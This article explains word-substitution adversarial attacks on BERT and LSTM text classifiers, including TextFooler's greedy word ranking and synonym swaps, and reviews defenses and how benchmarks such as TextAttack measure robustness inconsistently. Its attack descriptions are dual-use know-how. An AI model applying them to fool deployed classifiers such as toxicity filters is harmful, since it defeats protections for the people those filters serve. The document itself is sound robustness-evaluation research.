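# Benchmarks that compare defenses against adversarial text under the same attacks

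## Word-substitution attacks, the defenses against them, and why early results could not be compared

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a few categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, business or sport for a news item, and toxic or harmless for a comment. Since about 2018, the usual way to build one has been to take a language model already trained on a large body of unlabeled text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on labeled examples of the task. Much of the research on attacking classifiers used BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its base version has 110 million parameters, which is small by present standards. Once fine-tuned, it correctly labels about 92% of the reviews in a standard collection from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB).

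Changing one word can make a text classifier err. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a BERT-based classifier that rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The second sentence is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model errs even though the correct answer should stay the same. From 2018 on, researchers published many methods for finding such examples and many training methods meant to protect against them. Most papers tested their method with their own choice of attack, limits and measures. Later benchmarks ran the same attacks against many defenses and overturned some of the reported results.

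Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, one of those benchmarks, define the target of an attack with two conditions. Let *f* be the classifier and *x* a text whose correct label is *y*. An altered text *x′* is a valid adversarial example if

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and Sim(*x*, *x′*) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1 and ε is the lowest similarity the tester will accept. In practice a second model, often Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The similarity condition stands in for something no program can check, namely that a reader would still give the altered text its old label. Every attack therefore works with substitutes for human judgment, called constraints, and the choice of constraints turns out to matter a great deal.

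An attack also has a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Most of the attacks below are "black-box", meaning the attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label and confidence scores, but knows nothing of the model's inner workings. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that a spell checker can catch many misspellings. The attacks below therefore mostly replace whole words, since a spell checker won't flag a correctly spelled near-synonym.

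### A greedy attack on one film review

The best-known word-substitution attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* One of their examples is a review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." An LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, labeled the review negative.

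TextFooler first ranks the words by importance. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened review and records how far the score for "negative" falls. In an invented example, if the full review scores 0.95 and the review without "contrived" scores 0.70, the importance of "contrived" is 0.25. If deleting a word flips the label, the attack also adds the rise in the wrong label's score to that word's importance. It leaves out stop words such as "the" because replacing them would break the grammar.

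TextFooler starts with the most important word and lists up to 50 candidate replacements. It searches word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place related words near one another, and accepts only words whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7. Ordinary word vectors also place opposites such as "worst" and "better" close together, so TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.

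The attack then keeps only candidates that are the same part of speech as the word they replace and that leave the sentence similar enough to the original. The similarity check removes some bad swaps but not all. In another review, which calls animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

The attack tries each surviving candidate in the sentence and queries the classifier. If any of them flip the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word in the ranking. In the film review, it changed three of the twelve words, a perturbation rate of 25%. It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the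 LSTM classified the result as positive.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it never reverses a swap, and this limits the number of queries it needs. Against BERT, it averaged 166 queries for a short review and 1,134 for the much longer IMDB reviews. Most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in random order, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

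### How the other attacks differ

Most rival attacks keep this outline and exchange one or two of its parts:

- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, mixes word swaps with deliberate misspellings such as "fo0lish", which the classifier's dictionary does not contain.
- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, takes its candidates from BERT's own predictions of which words could stand at that position, so that they fit the surrounding sentence.
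- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, looks up synonyms in the dictionary WordNet and orders the swaps by weighing a word's importance together with the damage its best synonym does.
- The genetic attack, from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, is not greedy: it keeps a population of 60 altered texts, combines the most damaging ones, and adds new swaps for up to 20 generations.

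The limits they work under differ at least as much as the searches do.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Limits on the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Up to 50 neighbors among synonym-adjusted word vectors | Same part of speech; minimum sentence similarity; no cap on changed words |
| TextBugger | Misspellings; 5 neighbors among ordinary word vectors | Sentence similarity of 0.8; no cap on changed words |
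| BERT-Attack | BERT's top predictions for the position | In the TextAttack version: sentence similarity of 0.2; at most 40% of words changed |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; names of the same type | No numerical limit |
| Genetic attack | 8 neighbors among synonym-adjusted vectors, cut to 4 by a language model | At most 20% of words changed (25% for sentence pairs) |

### The defenses

The most direct defense is adversarial data augmentation. The defender attacks the model on its training texts, adds the altered texts under their original labels, and retrains the model. Early results were mixed. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews and saw no gain on new texts, although the model had learned the added ones almost perfectly. The number of possible word swap combinations grows exponentially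 with the length of a text, so any set of added examples covers only a small fraction of them.

Embedding-perturbation training does not need a synonym list. A classifier first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. During training, the defender shifts these vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss, the measure of its error, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. PGD and FreeLB are the main examples. Researchers first valued such methods on text because they improved accuracy on unaltered inputs.

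A small shift in an arbitrary direction may have little to do with real synonyms, however. Two methods therefore train on the region that a word and its synonyms span, which mathematicians call their convex hull. Every point in it is a weighted average of the vectors,

*v̂* = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ, with all weights at least 0 and summing to 1.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) proposed DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. During training, DNE draws random points from a region that includes a word's synonyms and their synonyms, then moves those points toward higher loss. At test time, it averages the predictions for several sampled copies of the input. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) proposed ASCC in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. ASCC searches the region spanned by a word's synonyms for the most damaging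 point. It adds a penalty that pushes the weights on those synonyms toward a single word, because an attacker can insert a synonym but not an average of several.

Interval bound propagation tries to prove that replacing words with listed synonyms cannot change a prediction. It draws the smallest box around the vectors of each word and all its synonyms, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take for any input inside the boxes. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the prediction. A method with such a guarantee is called a certified defense. However, the boxes contain a lot of empty space, and the bounds grow looser with every layer. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, an LSTM trained this way classified 76.8%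 of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 89.8% for ordinary training.

Randomized smoothing, the other certified approach, doesn't need access to the model's internals. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each and combines the results. *SAFER* (2020), by Ye and colleagues, makes the copies by swapping in random synonyms. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, masks random words instead. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search ranking, explains that if an attacker has changed only a few words and the defender hides many at random, the changed words will seldom all remain visible, and those that do are usually not enough to fool the classifier.

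### Why the results could not be compared

Jin and colleagues based their claim that TextFooler beats earlier attacks on its success rate and its perturbation rate, the percentage of words it changed. Against an LSTM on IMDB reviews, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and a perturbation rate of 5.1%. They listed 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack, and 86.7% and 6.9% for TextBugger. These figures make TextFooler look clearly better, and the paper presents them as a comparison on the same dataset and target model.

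But the rivals' figures match those in the rivals' own papers exactly, which suggests that Jin and colleagues copied them rather than rerunning the attacks. Those attacks were tested under different conditions. Alzantot and colleagues ran their genetic attack on reviews cut to 100 words, while the reviews used for TextFooler averaged 215. Roughly, 14.7% of 100 words is 15 swaps and 5.1% of 215 words is 11, so the nearly threefold gap in perturbation rate amounts to about four words per review. The genetic attack was also limited to eight candidates per word, compared with TextFooler's 50, and could change at most 20% of the text. TextBugger's 86.7% comes from a version that could read the model's gradients, which TextFooler could not.

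Accuracy under attack and the share of changed words also don't measure how strict an attack was. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT with and without its check on sentence similarity. On short reviews, removing the check lowered accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% and the share of changed words from 16.7% to 14.8%. The attack improved on both measures, but the average similarity to the original text dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. An attack can therefore score better on both measures by accepting poorer synonyms.

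Even for a single attack, results differed between papers. The genetic attack originally had a success rate of 97.0% and a perturbation rate of 14.7% against an IMDB classifier. Morris and colleagues ran a faster variant against an IMDB classifier of the same general type, with a stricter test of whether each new word fitted its context, and got 73.0% and 4.0%.

These differences carried over into defense papers, because how robust a defense appears depends on the attack used to test it. Li, Xu and colleagues list the settings that varied between papers: how the attacker generates synonyms, how often it may query the model, and how large a share of the words it may change. On long news articles, Li, Ma and colleagues measured about 1,600 queries per text for BERT-Attack, 4,400 for TextFooler and 28,500 for the genetic attack.

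Li, Xu and colleagues also object that most papers tested their defense against very few attacks, so a method could look strong because it happened to suit the one or two its inventors had picked. The DNE and ASCC papers, for example, used only the genetic attack and PWWS. Zhou and colleagues reported that an LSTM with DNE kept 77.2% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack, or 80.5% if the attack had to discard words that a language model rated unlikely in context. Dong and colleagues reported 79.0% for ASCC, which falls between those two figures, so which defense looks better depends on which version of the attack is used for DNE.

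The same language-model filter mattered far more for a weaker defense. Zhou and colleagues trained an LSTM with adversarial examples and found that it kept 56.6% accuracy with the filter on and 32.0% with it off.

The most serious objection is that the defenses were generally given the attacker's own synonym set. DNE, ASCC, SAFER and the methods based on interval bounds all need such a set, and Zhou and colleagues, for instance, took theirs from the genetic attack that they then used as a test. A real attacker has no reason to stick to the defender's list. Li, Xu and colleagues measured this advantage by running TextFooler against BERT classifiers on a collection of news items, giving the defender first the attacker's list and then one built from different word vectors. Accuracy under attack fell from 44.9% with the shared list to 28.7% without it for DNE, from 46.6% to 31.8% for SAFER, and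 from 39.0% to 28.2% for ASCC. Undefended BERT scored 19.1%, so more than half of each method's apparent gain had come from knowing in advance which words the attacker would use.

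## How robustness is measured, and how the measures disagree

The figures for shared and separate synonym lists are accuracies under attack. Researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of words the attack changed, the number of queries it made and, in more recent work, a performance drop rate. For classifiers, the drop rate is the same as the success rate. The other measures can rank two defenses differently.

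### Three measures built from three counts

Suppose a tester has *N* labeled texts and the classifier gets *C* of them right. An attack then works on those *C* texts and flips the prediction on *S* of them. The three most common measures are

clean accuracy = *C* / *N*

accuracy under attack = (*C* − *S*) / *N*

attack success rate = *S* / *C*

Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives (*C* − *S*) / *C*, which equals 1 − *S* / *C*. Therefore

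attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy).

Anyone who knows two of the three can calculate the third, provided the attack skips every text the classifier already gets wrong. TextAttack, the software toolkit in which most later benchmarks run their attacks, skips these texts. Its guide, *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, explains that such inputs already fool the model, so there is nothing to attack.

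Papers don't all state the same denominator. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, attack only correctly classified inputs, so they divide by *C*. Li, Xu and colleagues divide by "all texts attempted", which could mean *C* or *N*. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to fool a film-review classifier by changing single words, and ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews. They divide by "all perturbed sequences" and count a success whenever the classifier is wrong after the change. Their classifier was right on 93.8% of the test set, so it would have misclassified about ten of 170 random reviews before any words were changed. Read literally, the definition counts those ten as successes. OpenAttack, a rival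 toolkit to TextAttack, divides by the number of texts in the dataset it receives, so the two toolkits' rates match only if the user has removed the misclassified texts first.

How much this matters depends on the classifier's accuracy. The table applies three possible rules to two published results for TextFooler. The first is Li, Xu and colleagues' result for BERT on AG News, a collection of short news items. The second, from Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), is for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. RoBERTa answered only 59.9% of those correctly before the attack and 48.2% after it.

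| Rule for the success rate | BERT, news items | RoBERTa, commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped texts / texts right beforehand | 79.6% | 19.4% |
| Flipped texts / all texts | 74.5% | 11.6% |
| Texts wrong afterwards / all texts | 80.9% | 51.8% |

For BERT, the rules for calculating attack success give results about six points apart. For RoBERTa, the same attack looks weak under one rule and appears to succeed more than half the time under another. The published rates are 79.6% and 19.43%, so both benchmarks divide by the number of texts the classifier classified correctly before the attack.

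### Defenses that win on one measure and lose on the other

Accuracy under attack and the success rate can rank the same two defenses in opposite orders. Li, Xu and colleagues, who ran eleven defenses through the same attacks, obtained these results with TextFooler:

| Data | Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 58.9% |
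| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 68.3% |
| IMDB | DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 68.2% |

On AG News, augmentation has the higher accuracy under attack, but RanMASK has the lower attack success rate. The attacks ran on 1,000 texts, so the counts can be reconstructed. The augmented model classified about 939 texts correctly before the attacks, which succeeded on 553 of them and left 386 correct. RanMASK classified about 918 correctly, and the attacks succeeded on 539 and left 379. The attacks succeeded on a slightly smaller share of RanMASK's correct texts, but RanMASK ended with fewer correct because it started with fewer.

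More generally, when one defense has higher accuracy under attack than another, the attack's success rate against it is also higher if its relative lead under attack is smaller than its relative lead on clean texts. Here the ratios are 38.6 / 37.9 = 1.018 under attack and 94.4 / 91.7 = 1.029 on clean texts. When clean accuracies are this close, the two measures can disagree only about defenses that are nearly tied under attack. But in the IMDB tests of Zhou and colleagues, clean accuracy was 89.8% with ordinary training and 76.8% with interval bound propagation, a ratio of 1.17. If an attack lowered these to 70% and 60%, its success rate would be about 22% against both models, although the ordinary model would classify ten more reviews in every hundred correctly.

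On IMDB, FreeLB's accuracy is 1.05 times DNE's under attack and 1.03 times DNE's on clean texts, so accuracy under attack and attack success rate should both favor FreeLB. The identity gives success rates of 68.4% for FreeLB and 69.0% for DNE. The published rate for DNE is 68.2%, which would follow if DNE had classified only 88% of the attacked reviews correctly before the attack. Li, Xu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and everything else on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, so small mismatches are to be expected, and this one is large enough to reverse the ranking.

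Chance does not explain every mismatch in that benchmark. RanMASK's clean accuracy on IMDB is 92.3%, but its results under all three attacks imply a starting accuracy of about 86.5% on the attacked reviews. A random draw of 1,000 reviews would rarely change the figure by more than two points. The clean accuracy therefore seems to describe a different classifier from the one attacked, perhaps because the number of masked copies or the share of masked words differed between the clean run and the attacks.

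Accuracy under attack counts ordinary mistakes as well as those caused by the attack, so it suits people running a forum that filters toxic comments, who need to know how many comments the filter will label correctly while someone is attacking. Someone studying the effect of a training method may prefer the attack success rate, which leaves out ordinary mistakes. Either measure can mislead unless clean accuracy is reported too. Half of the IMDB test reviews are positive, so a program that labels every review positive has 50% accuracy under attack and an attack success rate of zero. It would beat every defense Li, Xu and colleagues tested on IMDB, including their own FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB that allows larger shifts of the word vectors during training. FreeLB++ kept 45.3% accuracy under TextFooler.

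### The performance drop rate is the success rate again

Wang and Lin, whose benchmark extends to more tasks and newer models, add a performance drop rate. Let *A*(*x*) be the text after the attack and *M* the score that an answer earns when the correct label is *y*. Summing over the test set,

drop rate = 1 − Σ *M*[*f*(*A*(*x*)), *y*] / Σ *M*[*f*(*x*), *y*].

In classification, *M* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The denominator is then the number of texts classified correctly before the attack, *C*, and the numerator is the number still classified correctly after it, *C* − *S*. The drop rate is therefore 1 − (*C* − *S*) / *C* = *S* / *C*, which is the attack success rate.

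In the published results, the average drop rate matches the mean attack success rate, as expected when each answer is either right or wrong. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the accuracy of undefended BERT fell from 91.54% to 6.59% under TextFooler and to 28.08% under TextBugger. The published success rates are 92.80% and 69.35%, with a mean of 81.075%. The published average drop rate is 81.06%, and the difference is rounding. For BERT trained with FreeLB, success rates of 90.69% and 65.43% average 78.06%, which is exactly the published drop rate. Leading on both measures therefore counts as a single result for a defense. The drop rate adds information only where answers can earn partial credit, as a translation might.

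Averaging over attacks can understate the danger, because a real attacker can try both and keep whichever works. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, that attacker would succeed on at least 92.80% of the sentences the model had right, compared with the average of 81.06%. The average can also improve when a defense helps only against the weaker attack. On SciTail, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and Lin trained BERT with TA-VAT, an embedding-perturbation method. The average drop fell from 58.69% to 55.20%, but all of the improvement came from TextFooler, the weaker attack on that data. TextBugger's success rate rose slightly, from 65.28% to 66.97%.

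### The share of changed words

For a text of *L* words *w*₁, …, *w*ₗ that the attack turns into *w′*₁, …, *w′*ₗ, the perturbation rate is

*ρ* = (number of positions where *wᵢ* ≠ *w′ᵢ*) / *L*.

Testers commonly average the perturbation rate over successful attacks only, because a failed attack yields no adversarial example. A high rate seems to favor the defender, since the attacker had to change more of the text, but the average leaves out the texts that the defense protected.

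In an invented example, an attack on ten texts of 20 words each flips an undefended model's prediction on nine of them. The easiest takes one changed word, the next takes two, and so on up to nine. The perturbation rate, the average share of words changed in successful attacks, is five words in 20, or 25%. A defense then blocks the six hardest attacks and leaves the three that need one, two and three words, so the rate falls to two words in 20, or 10%. The lower rate makes the defended model look easier to fool, even though the defense stopped two thirds of the successful attacks.

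The same thing happens when a tester makes an attack stricter. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's similarity limits and added a grammar checker, then ran both versions against BERT on short film reviews. The success rate fell from 91.1% to 10.6%, and the share of changed words fell from 18.9% to 11.1%. The second drop might look like a gain in efficiency on its own, but the stricter version succeeded on far fewer texts, and those needed few changes.

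A perturbation rate also differs from the cap that a tester sets on the share of words an attack may change. Attacks in TextAttack normally stop as soon as they succeed. If two swaps flip the classification of a 44-word news item, that item counts as 4.5% in the average, whether the cap was 10%, 30% or absent. Two attacks can therefore have the same average even if one of them was allowed to replace every word of a text that was hard to flip. Li, Xu and colleagues observed that attacks without a cap sometimes do replace every word.

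On short texts, the rate can exceed the cap. TextAttack's *max words perturbed* constraint rounds the permitted number of changes up to a whole word, so a 10% cap allows two changes to a 12-word review, or 16.7%. Another TextAttack setting always allows at least a set number of changes, whatever the percentage. If that number is four, an attack may alter 20% of a 20-word text under a 10% cap.

The same percentage cap or rate of changed words means more words in a longer text. Li, Xu and colleagues capped changes at 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB, where texts average 44 and 208 words. The 10% cap therefore allows about 21 changed words in an average review, while the 30% cap allows about 13 in an average news item. Undefended BERT also did worse on IMDB, keeping 10.3% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 19.1% on AG News.

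The same data are more informative as a curve showing the share of texts that the attack flips with at most one changed word, at most two, and so on. Texts that survive the attack stay in the denominator at every point, and readers can compare two attacks at the same number of changes even if their caps differed.

### What a query count measures

The query count is the number of times the attack calls the model, averaged over texts. Li, Xu and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of a stronger defense, reasoning that a difficult target takes more attempts. This would follow if every attack continued until it succeeded, but an attack also ends when it runs out of words to try, reaches the cap on changes or uses up its query budget.

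Average query counts also differ in which texts they include. Wang and Lin count the queries needed "to achieve success", while OpenAttack's evaluation code averages over all texts. Mozes and colleagues found that crowdworkers needed only 10.9 queries on average to produce a label-flipping review, whereas some algorithms needed thousands. But the crowdworkers flipped just 48.8% of the reviews, and they had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes on each one before moving on. If each unsuccessful review counts for those 15 rounds, the average over all 170 reviews is at least 13. People still need far fewer queries than the algorithms by either count, but a difference of this kind could easily determine which of two attacks ranks higher when their averages are closer.

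An attack that tries 50 candidates for every word and still fails makes many queries, while one whose candidates nearly all fail the similarity check makes few. When Morris and colleagues made TextFooler's limits stricter, its average fell from 77.0 queries to 27.1. They had not changed the classifier, so the average fell because the attack had fewer permissible words to try, not because the classifier had become easier to fool.

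Li, Xu and colleagues point out that attacks that use confidence scores also abandon a word if none of its replacements lowers the score of the correct label. If single changes barely affect a model's scores, the attack may therefore abandon words that would have mattered in combination. The count then depends on how thoroughly the attack searches as well as on how well the model resists it.

In their own AG News results, query count and accuracy under attack sometimes rank models in opposite orders. Against TextBugger, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 23.5% to 37.0%, but the average number of queries fell from 320.6 to 307.4. Against TextFooler, RanMASK required more queries than FreeLB++ (583.4 versus 419.1) but had lower accuracy under attack (37.9% versus 51.5%).

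The query budget seldom stopped these attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word, or 2,200 for a news item of average length, and TextFooler used 317 on average against undefended BERT. The number of queries also doesn't measure how much computation an attack requires. For every AG News query, RanMASK classifies 100 masked copies of the text, so 583 queries require about 58,000 classifications, which the operator of the defended model has to run.

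### How much of a ranking is chance

Attacks are slow, and testers often run them on a sample of the test set. If a model keeps a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen texts, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and the usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For 32% accuracy on 1,000 texts,

1.96 × √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,000) = 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The difference between two models tested on separate samples has a range about 1.4 times as wide, roughly 4 points.

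Many of the differences between defenses that Li, Xu and colleagues reported for AG News under TextFooler fall inside that range. ASCC, DNE, TA-VAT, FreeLB, SAFER and InfoBERT, another training method, all score between 28.2% and 31.8% and are too close to rank. So are augmentation at 38.6%, RanMASK at 37.9% and MixADA, which also trains on blends of examples, at 37.5%. Augmentation and RanMASK change order between the two measures, but this experiment could not have ranked them on either. FreeLB++, at 51.5%, leads all of these defenses by more than that range.

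FreeLB++'s lead is less certain on IMDB. Li, Xu and colleagues write that it surpasses all other defenses there "by a large margin under all attackers". It led the runner-up, SAFER, by 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack, but only the TextFooler lead exceeds the sampling error. FreeLB, TA-VAT, DNE and PGD scored between 26.0% and 29.4% under TextFooler, and these scores are also too close to rank.

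Attacking the same texts under every defense allows a more precise comparison, because the tester can ignore the texts on which two models have the same outcome. Some rankings would still be uncertain. For example, the gap between augmentation and RanMASK is seven texts out of 1,000. If the two models had different outcomes on 200 of those texts, which is plausible for such different methods, the gap would have a margin of error of about 28 texts either way.

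Success rates measured on smaller samples are less certain. Mozes and colleagues used 170 reviews, so the crowdworkers' success rate of 48.8% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. That margin is too wide to show reliably that they did better than BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from BERT's predictions and succeeded on 43.0% of the reviews.

Wang and Lin attack the whole test set, which reduces sampling error but doesn't eliminate it. On the 1,821 sentences of SST-2, BERT kept 41.6% accuracy under TextFooler with TTSO, a defense that flattens the model's probabilities during training, and 43.3% with Wang and Lin's variant, TTSO++. The margin of sampling error is about twice that gap. But TTSO++ did better than TTSO in all 24 of their comparisons, which covered four classification datasets, three models and two attacks. The comparisons share texts and models, so they are not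 24 independent trials, but such a consistent result is better evidence for TTSO++ than any single gap.

Sampling error accounts only for which texts were chosen. Retraining the same defense from a different random start can also change the result, so Morris and colleagues averaged their own training experiments over five runs.

### The figures a paper should report

Most of these problems disappear if a paper gives counts along with percentages. At a minimum, it should report the following for the defended model and for an undefended one trained on the same data:

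- clean accuracy on the full test set;
- for each attack separately, the number of texts in the sample, how many the model had right beforehand and how many the attack flipped, since clean accuracy on the sample, accuracy under attack and the success rate all follow from these;
- the attack's limits, including the cap on changed words, the minimum similarity, the number of candidates per word and the query budget;
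- the share of texts flipped within each number of changed words, with the failures left in the denominator;
- query counts for successful and failed attacks separately, with the reason the failed ones stopped;
- the sampling error and the spread over several training runs;
- the share of flipped texts to which human readers still give the original label.

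## Experiments that hold the attack's constraints fixed

When two papers list their attacks' limits, readers can see where the tests differed. To find out how much one difference mattered, someone has to rerun the attacks with only that setting changed. Before 2020, such experiments were slow to set up because each attack had its own code and papers often left out small settings. The TextAttack toolkit made these experiments much easier to set up by building every attack from four interchangeable parts.

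### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues define the parts in the paper that introduced the toolkit. The goal function decides whether an attack has succeeded and scores how close each altered text has come. The transformation proposes altered texts, the constraints accept or reject them, and the search method chooses which to try and in what order. A preset combination of the four is called a recipe. TextFooler's recipe looks like this:

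| Part | Setting for TextFooler |
|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label; a lower score for the correct label counts as progress |
| Transformation | Replace a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbors among synonym-adjusted word vectors |
| Constraints | Word similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other; sentence similarity of at least 0.84; no changes to stop words; no second change to the same word |
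| Search method | Rank the words by the effect of deleting each one, then replace them greedily in that order |

The recipe also shows details that are easy to miss in the original paper. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the lowest permitted word similarity, while the recipe uses 0.5. The sentence check compares each new text with the version just before the latest swap, so the text can end up far from the original even if every swap passes. The check also skips texts of fewer than 15 words. Film reviews in the MR dataset average 20 words, so many of them get no sentence check.

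The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, the set of altered texts that an attack may use. If a text has *W* words and each has *k* possible replacements, the transformation alone allows

(*k* + 1)^*W* − 1

altered texts. For a 20-word review with eight replacements per word, that is about 12 billion billion. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them. One attack may therefore succeed more often than another because it searches better, or because its constraints leave more texts to find. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that papers proposing a new search often changed the search space too, which makes the two explanations impossible to separate.

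A shared toolkit lets a researcher replace one part of an attack and keep the other three fixed. It also lets the same attack run on almost any classifier. Morris and colleagues explain in a later paper on the toolkit's design that the user only has to supply a short function that takes a list of texts and returns the model's predictions.

TextAttack launched with recipes for 16 published attacks. Rerunning them sometimes gave different success rates from those published. Against BERT, the TextFooler recipe succeeded on 88.7% of short movie reviews, close to the 86.7% in the original paper. On news items it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% in the paper. On IMDB the rate was 100%, compared with 85.0%, but that rerun covered only 100 reviews.

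The toolkit is still in use, and version 0.3.11 came out in August 2026. Its package page lists 21 recipes, 18 of which implement attacks from 2020 or earlier. The exceptions are A2T (2021), which its inventors designed for use during training; Bad Characters (2021), which inserts invisible or look-alike characters; and LEAP (2023), a variant of an older search method. None of the recipes uses a current large language model to rewrite text.

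A recipe's name doesn't fully specify the attack either, because the settings have changed over time. According to TextAttack's current documentation, BERT-Attack now tries 8 candidates per word by default, down from 48 in the original paper, to save time. Version 0.2.15 changed TextBugger's default settings and corrected query counts that had been too low, according to TextAttack's *Releases*. It also fixed the component that takes replacements from a language model, which had been picking the least likely words first. Two papers that ran "BERT-Attack in TextAttack" may therefore have run noticeably different attacks. On the package page, Morris and colleagues advise against comparing recipes without first giving them the same constraints.

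### How readers rated the altered texts

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues first sort constraints into four kinds. They illustrate each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

- Semantics: the text must keep its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
- Grammaticality: the change must not add errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
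- Overlap: the two texts must share most of their characters or words. A line full of misspellings breaks this, even if a reader can decipher it.
- Non-suspicion: the text must look unaltered. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical but obviously not Shakespeare.

The constraints on an attack depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarized paper needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may not mind alterations. An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this when the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

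Morris and colleagues then tested whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met the constraints their inventors had claimed. For each attack and dataset, they collected ten crowdworkers' ratings of each of 100 successful examples. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. TextFooler's examples came from attacks on BERT and the genetic attack's from attacks on an LSTM, so the two averages are not a fair ranking of the attacks.

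Jin and colleagues had found a much more favorable result for TextFooler. Their judges rated each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score on short film reviews was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the question the judges were asked. People tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. In one review, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Most of the sentence is unchanged, but BERT was hardly wrong to change its label from positive to negative.

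The crowdworkers often disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common rating for a text. An average over hundreds of texts is therefore more dependable than a single text's rating.

An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples from both attacks, the alterations raised the number of cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", from 20 to 294. Crowdworkers who saw a mixture of original and altered short reviews labeled 69.2% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook 43% of the altered reviews for originals.

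### TextFooler with stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues next tested how often TextFooler would succeed if it could use only replacements that readers accept. They kept its search and its source of synonyms but set the constraints from human ratings, and called the result TFAdjusted.

Morris and colleagues first had crowdworkers rate whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the ratings to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated altered texts at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 texts from each level. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. This limit isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's original 0.84, because TextFooler measured sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder and TFAdjusted uses a BERT model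 trained to judge similarity. TFAdjusted also rejects any swap that adds an error according to the grammar checker.

The average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. The Yelp average was still slightly below the required 4. Workers also found the altered texts harder to spot, and their accuracy on MR fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

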